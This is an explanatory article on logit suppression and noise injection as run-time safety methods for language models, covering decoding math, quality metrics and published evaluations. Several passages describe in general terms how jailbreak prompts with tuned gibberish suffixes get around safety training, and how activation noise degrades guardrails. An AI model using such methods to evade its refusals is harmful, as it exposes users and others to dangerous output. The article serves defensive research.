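# Logit suppression and noise injection as safety methods for language models: what they do to the quality of the text

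## How a language model chooses words, and where the two methods act

Logit suppression and noise injection change what a language model writes while it runs, without altering the model itself. Logit suppression lowers the scores of chosen words so that the model picks them less often or never. Noise injection adds random values to the model's input or internal computation, usually to disrupt an attack hidden in the prompt. Developers use both methods to reduce harmful output, but both also change harmless answers, which can become clumsier, more repetitive or less useful.

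### From scores to words

A language model reads and writes tokens: words, parts of words and punctuation marks. At each step it takes the text so far and computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which usually runs to tens of thousands of entries. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets ($T = 1$ leaves the logits unchanged). A decoding program uses these probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Each step depends on the tokens already picked, so changing one token can change the rest of the answer.

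For an example, take the opening "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", which Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, use to illustrate how a model can slide into describing violence. Suppose the vocabulary held only four tokens, with invented logits: "his" 3, "her" 2, "the" 1 and "at" 0. The common ways of picking the next token then give these probabilities:

| Decoding rule | his | her | the | at |
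|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.032 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.5 | 0.865 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| Sampling, temperature 2 | 0.455 | 0.276 | 0.167 | 0.102 |
| Greedy choice | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k sampling, k = 2 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.9 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0 |

Greedy choice always takes the token with the highest logit. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one and draws from those. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example, "his" and "her" add up to only 0.881, so when p is 0.9 the set also includes "the".

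*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) explains why improbable tokens are cut off. In one example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had to continue a news story about unicorns. Beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation as a whole, repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Sampling from the full distribution changed the subject to cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros". Each token in the tail of the distribution is improbable, but there are tens of thousands of them, and together they come up often enough to throw the text off topic or make it incoherent. A fixed k only partly solves this, because a small k makes the text bland when hundreds of continuations would be reasonable, and a large k lets nonsense back in when only one or two would be. Top-p instead adjusts the number of tokens kept at each step.

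An ordinary deployed model already discards tokens before any safety method is applied. Liu and colleagues write this truncation as setting the logits of the discarded tokens to minus infinity, and a program can ban a word with the same operation. Top-k and top-p discard improbable tokens, but a safety ban selects tokens by their meaning and so also discards some to which the model gave a high probability.

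### Suppression and noise on the same four tokens

Logit suppression acts just before the softmax. A ban sets a token's logit to minus infinity. In the example, banning "her" at temperature 1 changes the probabilities to 0.844 for "his", 0.114 for "the" and 0.042 for "at". A penalty subtracts a finite amount from the logit. Subtracting 2 from the logit of "her" lowers its probability to 0.040 and gives the other three 0.810, 0.110 and 0.040. In both cases, the other tokens gain the probability that was removed, whether or not they are safe, and keep their proportions to one another ("his" stays about 7.4 times as probable as "the").

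The usual yardstick for the size of such a change is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. With $p$ for the base model's distribution and $q$ for the altered one, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

and the natural logarithm gives it in units named nats. The ban on "her" comes to 0.27 nats and the penalty to 0.15. For a ban the formula reduces to $-\ln(1-m)$, where $m$ is the probability the base model gave to the banned token. Banning a token that the model almost never picks therefore moves the distribution hardly at all, while banning its favourite moves it a lot (1.03 nats for "his").

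Noise injection has no target, so it can make a harmful token more likely. Suppose a program adds the random numbers −0.9, +0.6, +0.2 and −0.3 to the four logits. The probability of "her" rises from 0.237 to 0.524, which makes it the most likely token. With the signs reversed, its probability would have fallen. The KL divergence of this draw is 0.24 nats, close to that of the ban, but the change is in the harmful direction. Noise can improve safety only where it disrupts harmful behaviour more easily than good behaviour. Most noise defences leave the logits alone because researchers are looking for such a place.

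### Where the change enters

Most modern chat models go through safety training before release. Developers fine-tune the model on examples and then on human preferences, so that it learns, among other things, to refuse dangerous requests with something like an apology. A jailbreak prompt gets around this training. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) describes a common kind, in which the attacker takes a request that the model would refuse and appends a string of near-gibberish characters that an algorithm has tuned until the model complies. The opening of the reply matters a great deal, because a reply that starts with "Sure" usually continues into harmful content, while one that starts with "Sorry" usually continues to refuse (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025, *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*).

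The program splits the prompt into tokens and replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers. The layers of the network then transform these lists step by step, producing intermediate values called activations. The model computes the logits from the last layer's activations. An intervention can act at any of these stages, and the stage determines how much access to the model it needs.

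| Point of entry | What the intervention changes | Main safety use | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt characters | Random insertions, replacements or deletions | Noise against jailbreak prompts | Sending text and reading replies |
| Embeddings | Random values added to the vectors of the user's tokens | Noise against jailbreak prompts | The model's input layer |
| Activations | Random values, or a calculated shift, inside the network | Calculated shifts to steer the text; noise mostly as a research probe | The model's internal layers |
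| Logits | Bans, penalties or corrections from a second model | Logit suppression | The scores at every step |

Most published "noise" defences belong in the first two rows. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a vote over the replies. Hase and colleagues add noise to the embeddings of the user's part of the prompt, to disrupt the attack string while keeping more of the request's meaning. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) reports that character changes can make an ordinary question unintelligible to the model, and proposes rewording the prompt in ways that preserve its meaning. Later work such as *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) refines the mathematics of SmoothLLM and still perturbs prompt characters. None of these methods adds noise to the logits. When a safety paper mentions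 "noise injection", it helps to check first what receives the noise, because results for a misspelled prompt are weak evidence about a randomly disturbed network.

Adding noise to the activations is a poor candidate for a defence, at least in its simplest form. Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to every layer and found that most of the open-weight models they tested gave harmful answers more often. They did this to test how brittle safety training is, rather than to propose a defence. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) also uses noise as a research tool. It disturbs the activations at one sentence and tests whether the model can identify the kind of disturbance.

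### From word filters to jailbreak defences

The oldest method in this family is the word filter, which sets the probability of listed words or phrases to zero. *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (2023), a survey by Deng, Cheng and colleagues, describes it as a tool for very explicit language. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a benchmark of sentence openings taken from the web, tested a filter on GPT-2 using a public list of profanity and slurs. Without the filter, an automatic classifier found at least one toxic result among 25 attempts for 48% of the non-toxic openings. With the filter the figure was 43%, so most of the toxicity evidently did not depend on the listed words.

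By then, researchers were looking for signals richer than a list. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, introduced PPLM, which attaches a small classifier to the model's activations. At each token, PPLM computes which direction to move the activations to improve the text's classifier score, then moves them that way, typically in three to ten small steps. The researchers gave an early warning that the text would quickly drift into improbable nonsense if nothing limited these changes, so PPLM also minimises the KL divergence from the unmodified model.

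Those steps made PPLM very slow, which helped move the work from the activations to the logits. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) trained a smaller language model to predict text under two labels, one desired and one undesired. Comparing its two predictions gives the probability, for every candidate token at once, that the text would still belong to the desired class. GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2, took 0.060 seconds per token on its own, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with PPLM. DExperts (2021) raised or lowered each logit by the difference between two helper models, an "expert" trained on acceptable text and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic text. BOLT is a simpler related method, which *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026) describes as adding learned biases directly to the logits.

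GPT-2 and its contemporaries had no safety training and could produce toxic text after an innocent opening. From 2023, the threat became people deliberately trying to get past the refusals of chat models, which turn down most plainly dangerous requests. SmoothLLM and its successors were developed to counter these attempts, and the logit methods adapted too. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025), for example, pairs a large model with a small safety-focused one and switches between two ways of combining their candidate tokens, depending on how closely the two models' predictions match. With GPT-2, a steering method had a lot of bad text to remove. A modern model is already safe on nearly all ordinary requests, so the same amount of interference improves safety much less on those requests but can harm quality just as much.

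### Why developers intervene this late

The main argument for intervening at run time is the drawbacks of retraining, the obvious alternative. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) lists them: fine-tuning is expensive, it can reduce a model's general abilities or damage its existing safety, and developers must repeat it whenever the base model or the objective changes. Intervening at run time leaves the base model unchanged. Some run-time methods still need a trained helper, but a small one. Liu and colleagues trained a useful pair of helpers with roughly 650 toxic comments and about three minutes of fine-tuning on one graphics processor.

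The other attraction is that the operator can change the strength at will. Dathathri and colleagues compare the strength of their method to a control knob, and setting it to zero restores the original model exactly. In the four-token example, changing one number, the penalty on "her", from 2 to 4 cuts that token's probability from 0.040 to 0.006. An operator could run the same model with a strict setting for one group of users and a mild one for another.

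Adjusting a model's token scores requires access to them. Liu and colleagues could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's interface, which returned the 100 most probable tokens at each step, so DExperts could adjust only those. Adding noise to the prompt's characters doesn't require scores, and Robey and colleagues list compatibility with closed models as one of its advantages.

### Tokens against answers

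The main difficulty is that these methods act on tokens or vectors, while harm depends on the whole answer in its context. The word "her" is harmless in itself, and banning it after "he grabbed" makes "his" and "the" more likely, but "the" can lead to "the knife" as easily as to "the door". *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (2024) makes the same objection to word lists, because people can write a biased sentence entirely in neutral words, and a list long enough to prevent that would remove words that ordinary writing needs. Deng and colleagues give the example of "I agree with you", which is harmless on its own but harmful as a reply to an abusive message.

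Einbinder and colleagues formalise the difficulty of acting before an answer is complete. In their setup, a judge marks only complete answers as safe or unsafe, so a method that acts earlier must estimate the probability that the answer will turn out safe, given the prompt and the tokens so far. They call this probability the value. It can fall and then recover, as when an answer about poisons looks bad for a sentence and then turns into first-aid advice. A filter that acts when the value falls has altered an answer that needed no help, which they call an unnecessary intervention. Researchers usually score attacks only on the finished answer, using the attack success rate, which is the share of jailbreak prompts that obtain a harmful answer. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) objects that this discards how the model moved towards refusing or complying, although the logits give evidence of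 that movement at every step.

Adding noise to the prompt avoids judging individual tokens, but it also damages harmless prompts. SmoothLLM scrambles characters throughout every prompt because nobody can tell in advance whether a prompt contains an attack string, or where. The method depends on attack strings breaking under fewer random edits than ordinary requests do. That is plausible for a finely tuned string of gibberish, but much less so for a jailbreak in fluent English, which can survive a few typing errors about as well as any other sentence.

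## Measuring what an intervention does to the text

An intervention can harm a text's fluency, diversity or utility, and no single score covers all three. Suppose a suppression method reacts to words such as "kill" and "shoot", and an evaluator tries three benign prompts. Asked how to kill a frozen program, the base model writes "Open Task Manager, select the program and click End task." Asked what temperature kills yeast, it writes "Yeast dies at about 60 degrees Celsius." Asked how to shoot a portrait indoors, it writes "Put the person near a window and turn off the flash." The altered model answers all three prompts with "Sorry, I can't help with that." This reply is fluent, so a fluency score would miss the loss of diversity and utility.

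| Measure | Base model | Stock refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Grammatical answers | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Different words ÷ all words, within each answer (average) | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Different words ÷ all words, all answers together | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Questions answered | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The first three rows show no damage. The fourth shows the repetition, and with 100 prompts the refusal's score in that row would fall to 0.01, but only the last row shows that the model has become useless.

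### Fluency

The standard measure of fluency is perplexity. A scoring model reads the finished text, and the evaluator collects the probability it gives to each token in turn. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the scoring model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

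Repetitive text is easy to predict, so it can have a very low perplexity, which counts as a good score. Suppose a model writes a ten-token sentence and the scoring model gives every token a probability of 0.1. The perplexity is 10. If the first model then writes the same sentence four more times, and the scoring model gives each repeated token a probability of 0.9, the perplexity of the whole passage drops to 1.7.

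*Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (Pynadath and Zhang, 2025) compares several steering methods on three measures of fluency: perplexity, a count of repeated three-token sequences, and a classifier's estimate of the probability that a text is grammatical. On a detoxification task, perplexity alone would have ranked two of the methods, COLD and MuCOLA, in the wrong order. COLD had a lower perplexity (38.9 against 58.0), but its text was slightly less grammatical (0.667 against 0.691) and had four times as many repeats (0.024 against 0.006).

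Perplexity also depends on which model computes it, so scores from different models are not comparable. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, steered GPT-2-Large and scored its text with the larger GPT-2-XL. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, used the base model itself as the scorer. Perplexity then partly measures distance from the base model, so a well-written safe answer scores as disfluent if the base model would rarely have produced it.

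Averaging can also make severe damage to one text look like mild damage to all of them. If 99 texts have a perplexity of 10 and one broken text has 1,000, the mean is 19.9. The median is still 10, and reporting it alongside the mean takes little extra work.

### Diversity

The usual diversity score, distinct-n, divides the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens or words) by the length of the text. The third and fourth rows of the table above both show distinct-1, one measured within answers and the other across them, and they give opposite results for the refusal. A paper that reports "diversity" therefore needs to specify which it measured.

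Distinct-n also depends on length. A 500-word answer has to reuse words like "the" and "of", while a ten-word answer can easily avoid repetition, so an intervention that shortens answers raises distinct-n without making the text more varied. Gibberish also scores well because random words seldom repeat. If noise makes the model pick improbable tokens, distinct-n will rise even as the text becomes incoherent, so a higher score counts as an improvement only if fluency has held steady.

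Self-BLEU measures how similar the answers in a set are to one another. It is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that counts the n-grams a text shares with reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each answer against the others and averages the results, so a high value means low diversity, and identical answers score the maximum. Because it compares only wording, ten paraphrases of the same refusal would look fairly diverse.

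The stock-refusal problem appears in a real chatbot in *Learn What NOT to Learn* (Khalatbari, Bang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers measured the share of template sentences across the whole dataset and the number of different words within each reply. The second measure did not reveal the templates. The untuned chatbot used them in 10.17% of its output, far more than any other system tested, yet it had the highest within-reply diversity (23.3, against 18.7 for the same model after fine-tuning on a safety dataset). The researchers suggest that the templates supplied part of this diversity, but it was at most a small part. If the other replies were about as varied as the fine-tuned model's, each template would have needed more than 60 different words to raise the average that far. Longer replies in general are a likelier cause, since the measure is a plain count.

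### Closeness to the base model

Some measures capture only how far the altered model has moved from the original. MAUVE, for example, turns each text in two collections into an embedding, groups the embeddings into clusters and compares how the two collections are distributed across those clusters. The score falls if the altered model writes things the reference collection lacks or stops writing things the reference contains. A score of 1 means the two collections are indistinguishable.

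MAUVE was designed to compare machine text with human text, but Troshin and colleagues used the unguided model's own output as the reference, with 1,000 prompts and one cluster for every ten texts. This is a sensible way to detect side effects, but it also counts the removal of toxic text as a departure from the reference, so a method that works perfectly on a toxic model cannot score 1. MAUVE also compares whole collections of text, so it can't identify which answers changed.

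Embedding similarity can be measured for each answer separately. Einbinder and colleagues encoded each altered answer and the base model's answer to the same prompt with a small sentence-embedding model, then took the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Identical texts score 1. Two ordinary samples from an unaltered model also differ from each other, so an evaluator should measure their similarity first and judge the intervention against it.

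Embeddings capture the subject of a text better than its correctness. "Take two tablets" and "take twelve tablets" have similar embeddings, though the second could be a fatal dose. Embeddings can also change little when the language is broken. Pynadath and Zhang used BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual tokens with those of a reference text, on a keyword task where the model had to include a given word in its text. Across four methods, the scores ranged only from 0.808 to 0.830, while average perplexity ranged from 23 to 475.

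### Utility

Most evaluators now measure general usefulness with a judge model. AlpacaEval has a strong language model compare a system's answers to about 800 instructions with a fixed reference model's answers, and reports how often the system wins. Arena-Hard does the same with 500 harder prompts drawn from real users. The natural reference model for testing an intervention is the same model without it, and a 50% win rate then means no loss.

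Judge models tend to pick longer answers, and the order in which the two answers are presented can change the result. AlpacaEval has a version that corrects for length, and running every comparison in both orders removes much of the order effect. A win rate also measures how often an answer is worse, but not by how much. If an intervention makes every answer very slightly clumsier and the judge detects the difference each time, the win rate falls to zero, just as it would if every answer were ruined.

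IFEval doesn't use a judge. Its roughly 500 prompts contain instructions that a simple program can check, such as writing more than 400 words or using no commas. The score is quick to compute and repeatable, but the program doesn't check whether the text makes sense, so 500 words of nonsense would pass the length check. AlpacaEval and IFEval can therefore produce conflicting results for the same method, as they do for some noise defences.

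Task accuracy, the share of correct answers on a set of mathematics or general-knowledge questions, has the clearest meaning of all these scores but covers the least text. A multiple-choice question may need only one token from the model, and an intervention that ruins a page of prose can leave that token unchanged. Any success rate with a narrow criterion has this weakness. In the keyword task, MuCOLA and COLD both included the required word 100% of the time, but the grammar classifier gave their text only 0.248 and 0.205. A third method, BOLT, included the word 99.1% of the time with a grammar score of 0.705, which is a better result overall.

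Human ratings remain the reference for all of these measures, and they are the only way to check whether the automatic scores measure what evaluators think they do. They are slow and expensive to collect, so samples are small, and raters who see one short text at a time will miss a stock phrase that appears in every tenth answer.

### The RealToxicityPrompts protocol

Much of the evidence on logit suppression comes from one test format, in which models continue sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts. Troshin and colleagues follow the usual procedure, sampling 25 continuations of at most 20 new tokens for each of 10,000 openings. Perspective API, a toxicity classifier that outside researchers can query but not inspect, then scores each continuation between 0 and 1. They report average maximum toxicity, which is the highest of each opening's 25 scores, averaged over all openings, and the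 toxic rate, which is the share of openings with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5. They use distinct n-grams and perplexity to measure text quality.

Taking the worst of 25 continuations makes rare failures visible, but it also makes the same proportional improvement look smaller on a worse model. If each continuation has a probability $q$ of being toxic, the toxic rate is $1-(1-q)^{25}$. Halving $q$ from 2% to 1% lowers the toxic rate from 40% to 22%, a cut of nearly half. For a much worse model, halving $q$ from 10% to 5% lowers it from 93% to 72%, a cut of less than a quarter.

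Perspective's scores also change over time because its owners update it, so figures from different years may not be comparable. Troshin and colleagues had to re-score the output of three earlier methods before comparing it with the output of their own. They repeated the test with an open-weight classifier, which anyone can keep fixed, and found the same relative results. They also warn that a very low score does not prove that a text is safe.

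The test's main weakness for judging quality is that 20 tokens is only about fifteen English words, and the damage from these methods builds up over a text. If an intervention changes the model's choice at 1% of steps, 82% of 20-token continuations contain no change, compared with 0.7% of 500-token answers. After the first change, the model is continuing a text that it would not have written, and later changes add to the drift. Fifteen words are also too few for a model to repeat a paragraph, contradict its own opening or lose track of an argument. The test can't measure utility either, because a sentence opening has no correct continuation. Passing it shows that a model can write a harmless half-sentence under the intervention, which is weak evidence about a chat model that writes whole pages.

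### When automatic scores and readers disagree

Welbl and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known warning about these scores in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, which dates from the GPT-2 era. They found that fairly basic interventions could do very well on the automatic RealToxicityPrompts measures. But after strong interventions, human raters often disagreed with the classifier about the texts it still scored as highly toxic. The interventions also made the models worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects, and the toxicity score did not reflect this.

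The disagreement can arise because false alarms make up a larger share of flags as toxic text becomes rarer. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. When 10% of a model's output is toxic, about one flag in six is a false alarm. If an intervention cuts the toxic share to 1%, more than two flags in three are false alarms. Strengthening the intervention further then mostly removes harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags, which still improves the score.

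Fluency scores can fail in the same way. Khalatbari and colleagues compared their fine-tuned chatbot with a version fine-tuned on a safety dataset in the ordinary way and with Defender, a run-time method that finds the tokens likely to have caused an unsafe reply, masks them and generates the reply again. Defender's perplexity (8.1) was close to that of the researchers' own model (7.3) and far better than that of the ordinary fine-tuned one (15.7). In paired comparisons, however, human raters found the researchers' model almost five times as fluent as the ordinary one and nearly six times as fluent as Defender. The researchers tested their own version of Defender, adapted to single replies, so the comparison may be unfair to the original, but it still shows that a run-time method can score well on perplexity while producing text that readers find much less fluent.

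There is less evidence on whether modern judge models rate steered text reliably. Wang and colleagues steered LLaMA-3-8B by shifting the activations of selected attention heads, which are small units within each layer, and had GPT-4o-mini rate the fluency of the output. They then gave 60 randomly chosen texts, 20 from each of three datasets, to two people who did not know which method had produced them. On a scale from 0 to 2, the human raters scored the steered text slightly lower than the base model's (1.79 against 1.89). GPT-4o-mini rated the steered text higher on one dataset (1.74 against 1.50) and lower on the other two, and its average across all three was 1.46 for both. Either the judge missed a small loss that people noticed, or the human raters were given an unlucky sample, and these results aren't enough to tell which. The human raters also found a 23% fall in toxicity, from 0.240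 to 0.184, which is a difference of about three texts out of 60.

### Running a sound test

For a fair test, the evaluator should choose the prompts before tuning anything. The set needs attack prompts, ordinary benign prompts, and benign prompts that look dangerous, like the one about the frozen program. Both models should run with the same temperature, truncation rule and length limit, and the limit should allow answers as long as those people will get in practice. The final score should exclude the prompts used to tune the method. Wang and colleagues split their data in two, chose the heads and computed the shifts on one half, measured the results on the other, and then swapped the halves.

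Next comes a sweep of the strength, from zero up to the point where the text visibly breaks. A single setting proves little, because any method can look gentle at a low strength and safe at a high one. Wang and colleagues' sweep on ParaDetox, a dataset of toxic sentences with polite rewrites, shows what a safety score on its own would have recommended:

| Model and number of heads shifted | Strength | Toxicity | Perplexity | Judged fluency (0 to 2) |
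|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, 72 heads | 5 | 0.323 | 14.0 | 1.28 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, 72 heads | 10 | 0.011 | 29.9 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B, 18 heads | 2 | 0.289 | 9.5 | 1.79 |
| Mistral-7B, 18 heads | 5 | 0.046 | 71.8 | 0.30 |

Toxicity nearly disappears in the second and fourth rows because the model has largely stopped writing coherent language, and a toxicity classifier tends to give broken text low scores. A perplexity of 29.9 would not cause much concern by itself either, and only the fluency rating makes the damage obvious.

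The results of the sweep belong on a plot, with safety on one axis, quality on the other, and one point for each strength. Strength settings have no common unit, so comparing two methods at "medium" strength is meaningless. Einbinder and colleagues, for example, varied their own method's setting from 0.05 to 0.85 and a competitor's from 0.2 to 10. With a plot, the evaluator can pick a level of safety and see how much quality each method loses at that level, as Troshin and colleagues do.

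The evaluator should then separate the prompts whose base answer was already safe from the rest, as Einbinder and colleagues do. Suppose the average helpfulness score falls by 0.1. The score may have fallen by 0.5 on the 20% of prompts where the base answer was unsafe, in which case the model is refusing what it should refuse. Or it may have fallen by 0.125 on the 80% where the base answer was already safe, in which case the intervention only does harm. Because sampling is random, a prompt can get a safe base answer on one draw and an unsafe one on the next, so it helps to draw the base answer several times before sorting the prompts.

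The classifier used to evaluate the text must be independent of the one used to steer the model, because a method that searches for high-scoring text will also find text that the steering classifier scores wrongly. Pynadath and Zhang measured this on a task where the model had to write with positive sentiment. BOLT scored higher than MuCOLA on the steering classifier (0.903 against 0.841) but lower on an outside classifier trained on Yelp reviews (0.747 against 0.843). MuCOLA also scored higher on a second outside classifier. On detoxification, the steering classifier exaggerated the difference between COLD and BOLT. It rated COLD's text about twice as toxic as BOLT's (0.136 against 0.065), while Perspective rated 10.2% of COLD's text as toxic against 6.8% of BOLT's. The average maximum toxicity was almost the same for both (0.266 for COLD and 0.264 for BOLT).

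Einbinder and colleagues' test is otherwise careful, but it relies on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both to label the training data for the steering classifier and to judge the safety and helpfulness of the results. Llama was also one of the three models tested. If it mislabels some kind of harm as safe, the classifier learns the same error and the evaluation can't reveal it. The competing methods used the same classifier, so the ranking of methods is more trustworthy than the absolute safety figures. The paper also reports embedding similarity and scores from a separate reward model, neither of which has this problem.

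Every plotted point needs an error bar. Einbinder and colleagues average each point on their main plots over 500 prompts and show one standard error either way. For a rate $p$ over $n$ prompts, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, so a safety rate of 90% on 500 prompts has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points and a 95% interval of about 2.6 points either way. Many published differences are small relative to their standard errors. In one of the same paper's comparisons, the new method scores 0.935 ± 0.017 for harmlessness and a competitor scores 0.905 ± 0.021. If the two samples are treated as independent, the difference of 0.030 is barely larger than its standard error of 0.027. Running both methods on the same prompts and analysing the difference prompt by prompt usually gives a more precise estimate without requiring more prompts.

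Measuring rare failures takes far more prompts. If a test finds no unsafe answers in 500 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% (the 95% upper limit is roughly $3/n$ when none of $n$ attempts fails). For a service with a million requests a day, that would mean up to 6,000 unsafe answers daily.

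## Banning or penalising listed tokens

The simplest form of logit suppression subtracts a fixed number from the logit of each listed token at every step, whatever the prompt and whatever the model has written so far. For a ban, the number is infinite. A short formula gives the effect on a single step, but the effect on a whole answer also depends on what the model would have written next, which the method does not take into account.

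### The cost of one step

Let $m$ be the total probability that the base model gives to the listed tokens at some step. As with a single banned token, a ban costs $-\ln(1-m)$ nats, and every other token's probability grows by a factor of $1/(1-m)$. A penalty of $b$ multiplies the odds of the listed tokens by $e^{-b}$, which changes their share to

$$m' = \frac{m\,e^{-b}}{1-m+m\,e^{-b}}$$

and costs $-\ln(1-m+m\,e^{-b}) - b\,m'$ nats. If $m$ is 0.2, a ban costs 0.22 nats, while a penalty of 2 leaves 3.3% on the listed tokens and costs 0.12.

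| Share before | Cost of a ban | Share left, penalty 2 | Cost, penalty 2 | Share left, penalty 5 | Cost, penalty 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.14% | 0.006 | 0.007% | 0.010 |
| 20% | 0.22 | 3.3% | 0.12 | 0.17% | 0.21 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 55% | 0.41 | 5.7% | 1.96 |

In the bottom row, a penalty of 2 still leaves the listed tokens more likely than all the others combined. This helps when the user has asked for an essay about a listed word, but it also means the penalty has the least effect when a jailbreak prompt has made the harmful token almost certain.

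Banning a highly probable token makes poor alternatives much more likely. If the banned token had a probability of 99%, every other token becomes 100 times as likely, so a poor alternative rises from 0.05% to 5%. Top-p sampling does not prevent this if it runs after the ban, because it keeps the most probable of the remaining tokens, including ones it would have discarded before the ban.

The effects of a ban add up over a text. If listed tokens held 0.1% of the probability at every step, a ban would make the model diverge from the base model by about 0.5 nats over 500 tokens, and 39% of the base model's answers would have contained a listed token. In practice the effect is much more uneven. Banning a list of slurs has almost no effect on a cookery assistant, but a history teacher who asks for a faithful quotation from a racist speech gets a damaged one. That damage would barely change an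 average over ordinary prompts.

### Two equally likely openings

Suppose a system bans the word "kill", and a user asks how to stop a frozen program on Linux. The base model starts half its answers with "Run the command" and half with "Press Ctrl+C". After "Run the command", it writes "kill" 90% of the time and "top" 10% of the time. "Top" mostly lists what is running, so it is a poor answer.

The ban has no effect at the first step, because neither opening contains a listed word. Half the answers therefore still start with "Run the command", and all of those now continue with "top". The alternative, called conditioning on the safe answers, is to discard every complete answer that contains a listed word and leave the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

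| Answer | Base model | Step-by-step ban | Conditioning on safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the command kill | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Run the command top | 5% | 50% | 9% |
| Press Ctrl+C | 50% | 50% | 91% |
| KL divergence from the base model | 0 | 1.15 nats | 0.60 nats |

Banning and conditioning both remove the listed word completely, but banning produces almost twice the KL divergence from the original model and makes the bad answer ten times as common as before. Conditioning has the smallest KL divergence of any method that never produces a listed word.

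Researchers have studied this distortion mostly in grammar-constrained decoding, where a program masks every token that would break the rules of a formal language, so that the model writes valid code or well-formed data. Park, Wang and colleagues showed in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024) that such masking can distort the model's distribution. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a model picks binary strings of length five at random, and the grammar allows only zeros after an initial 0. That leaves 17 valid strings, 16 of which start with 1, so each should come up once in 17 draws. With masking, the model still starts with 0 half the time, and only zeros can follow, so 00000 comes up in half of all draws.

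Masking distorts the output just as much when the only continuation left is a very unlikely one. In *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) consider a model that starts with A half the time and may not write AA. Even if B follows A with a probability of only 0.0001, masking makes AB half of all output. This happens because the mask checks only whether a text can still be completed validly, not how likely the valid completions are (*GrammarRL*, 2026).

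There is an exact correction, which *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes for grammars. At each step, the sampler multiplies each token's probability by the chance that a text continuing from that token will be valid, then rescales. In the Linux example, that chance is 0.1 after "Run the command" and 1 after "Press Ctrl+C", so the weights are 0.05 and 0.5, which rescale to 9% and 91%. Calculating the chance exactly means summing over every possible continuation, which is impractical for real text, so a usable method has to estimate it, as value-based methods do for safety.

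### Trading computing time for quality

Rejection sampling gives the right distribution without any estimate. The program generates whole answers until one contains no listed token. If each token has a probability $p$ of being listed, an answer of $d$ tokens needs $1/(1-p)^d$ attempts on average. For 500 tokens, that is 1.6 attempts when $p$ is 0.1% and 152 when $p$ is 1%.

Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, speeds this up by recording each rejected text and removing its probability before the next attempt. It still restarts from the beginning after each rejection, and it is slow when there are many different ways to fail. Melcer and colleagues' method, AprAD, keeps part of the rejected text and usually resumes from a recent point where the model had several plausible options. Its output does not exactly follow the conditioned distribution. In a simulation where the ideal distribution was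 known and one opening had only one valid continuation, step-by-step masking ended up 0.38 nats from the ideal, AprAD 0.15 and ASAp 0.001.

Melcer and colleagues then tested the methods on real text. They asked Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight chat model, to do five simple tasks, such as describing elephants or explaining how to tie a tie, without using a given vowel. Each method wrote up to 200 tokens for each of 25 prompts. Four AI researchers divided the 100 results among themselves and rated them without knowing which method had produced which text.

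| Method | Quality (1 to 5) | Keeps to the intent of the rule (1 to 3) | Model runs per token of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 4.68 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Step-by-step ban | 3.56 | 2.32 | 1 |
| AprAD | 4.52 | 2.84 | 4.2 |
| ASAp | 1.72 | 2.36 | 321 |

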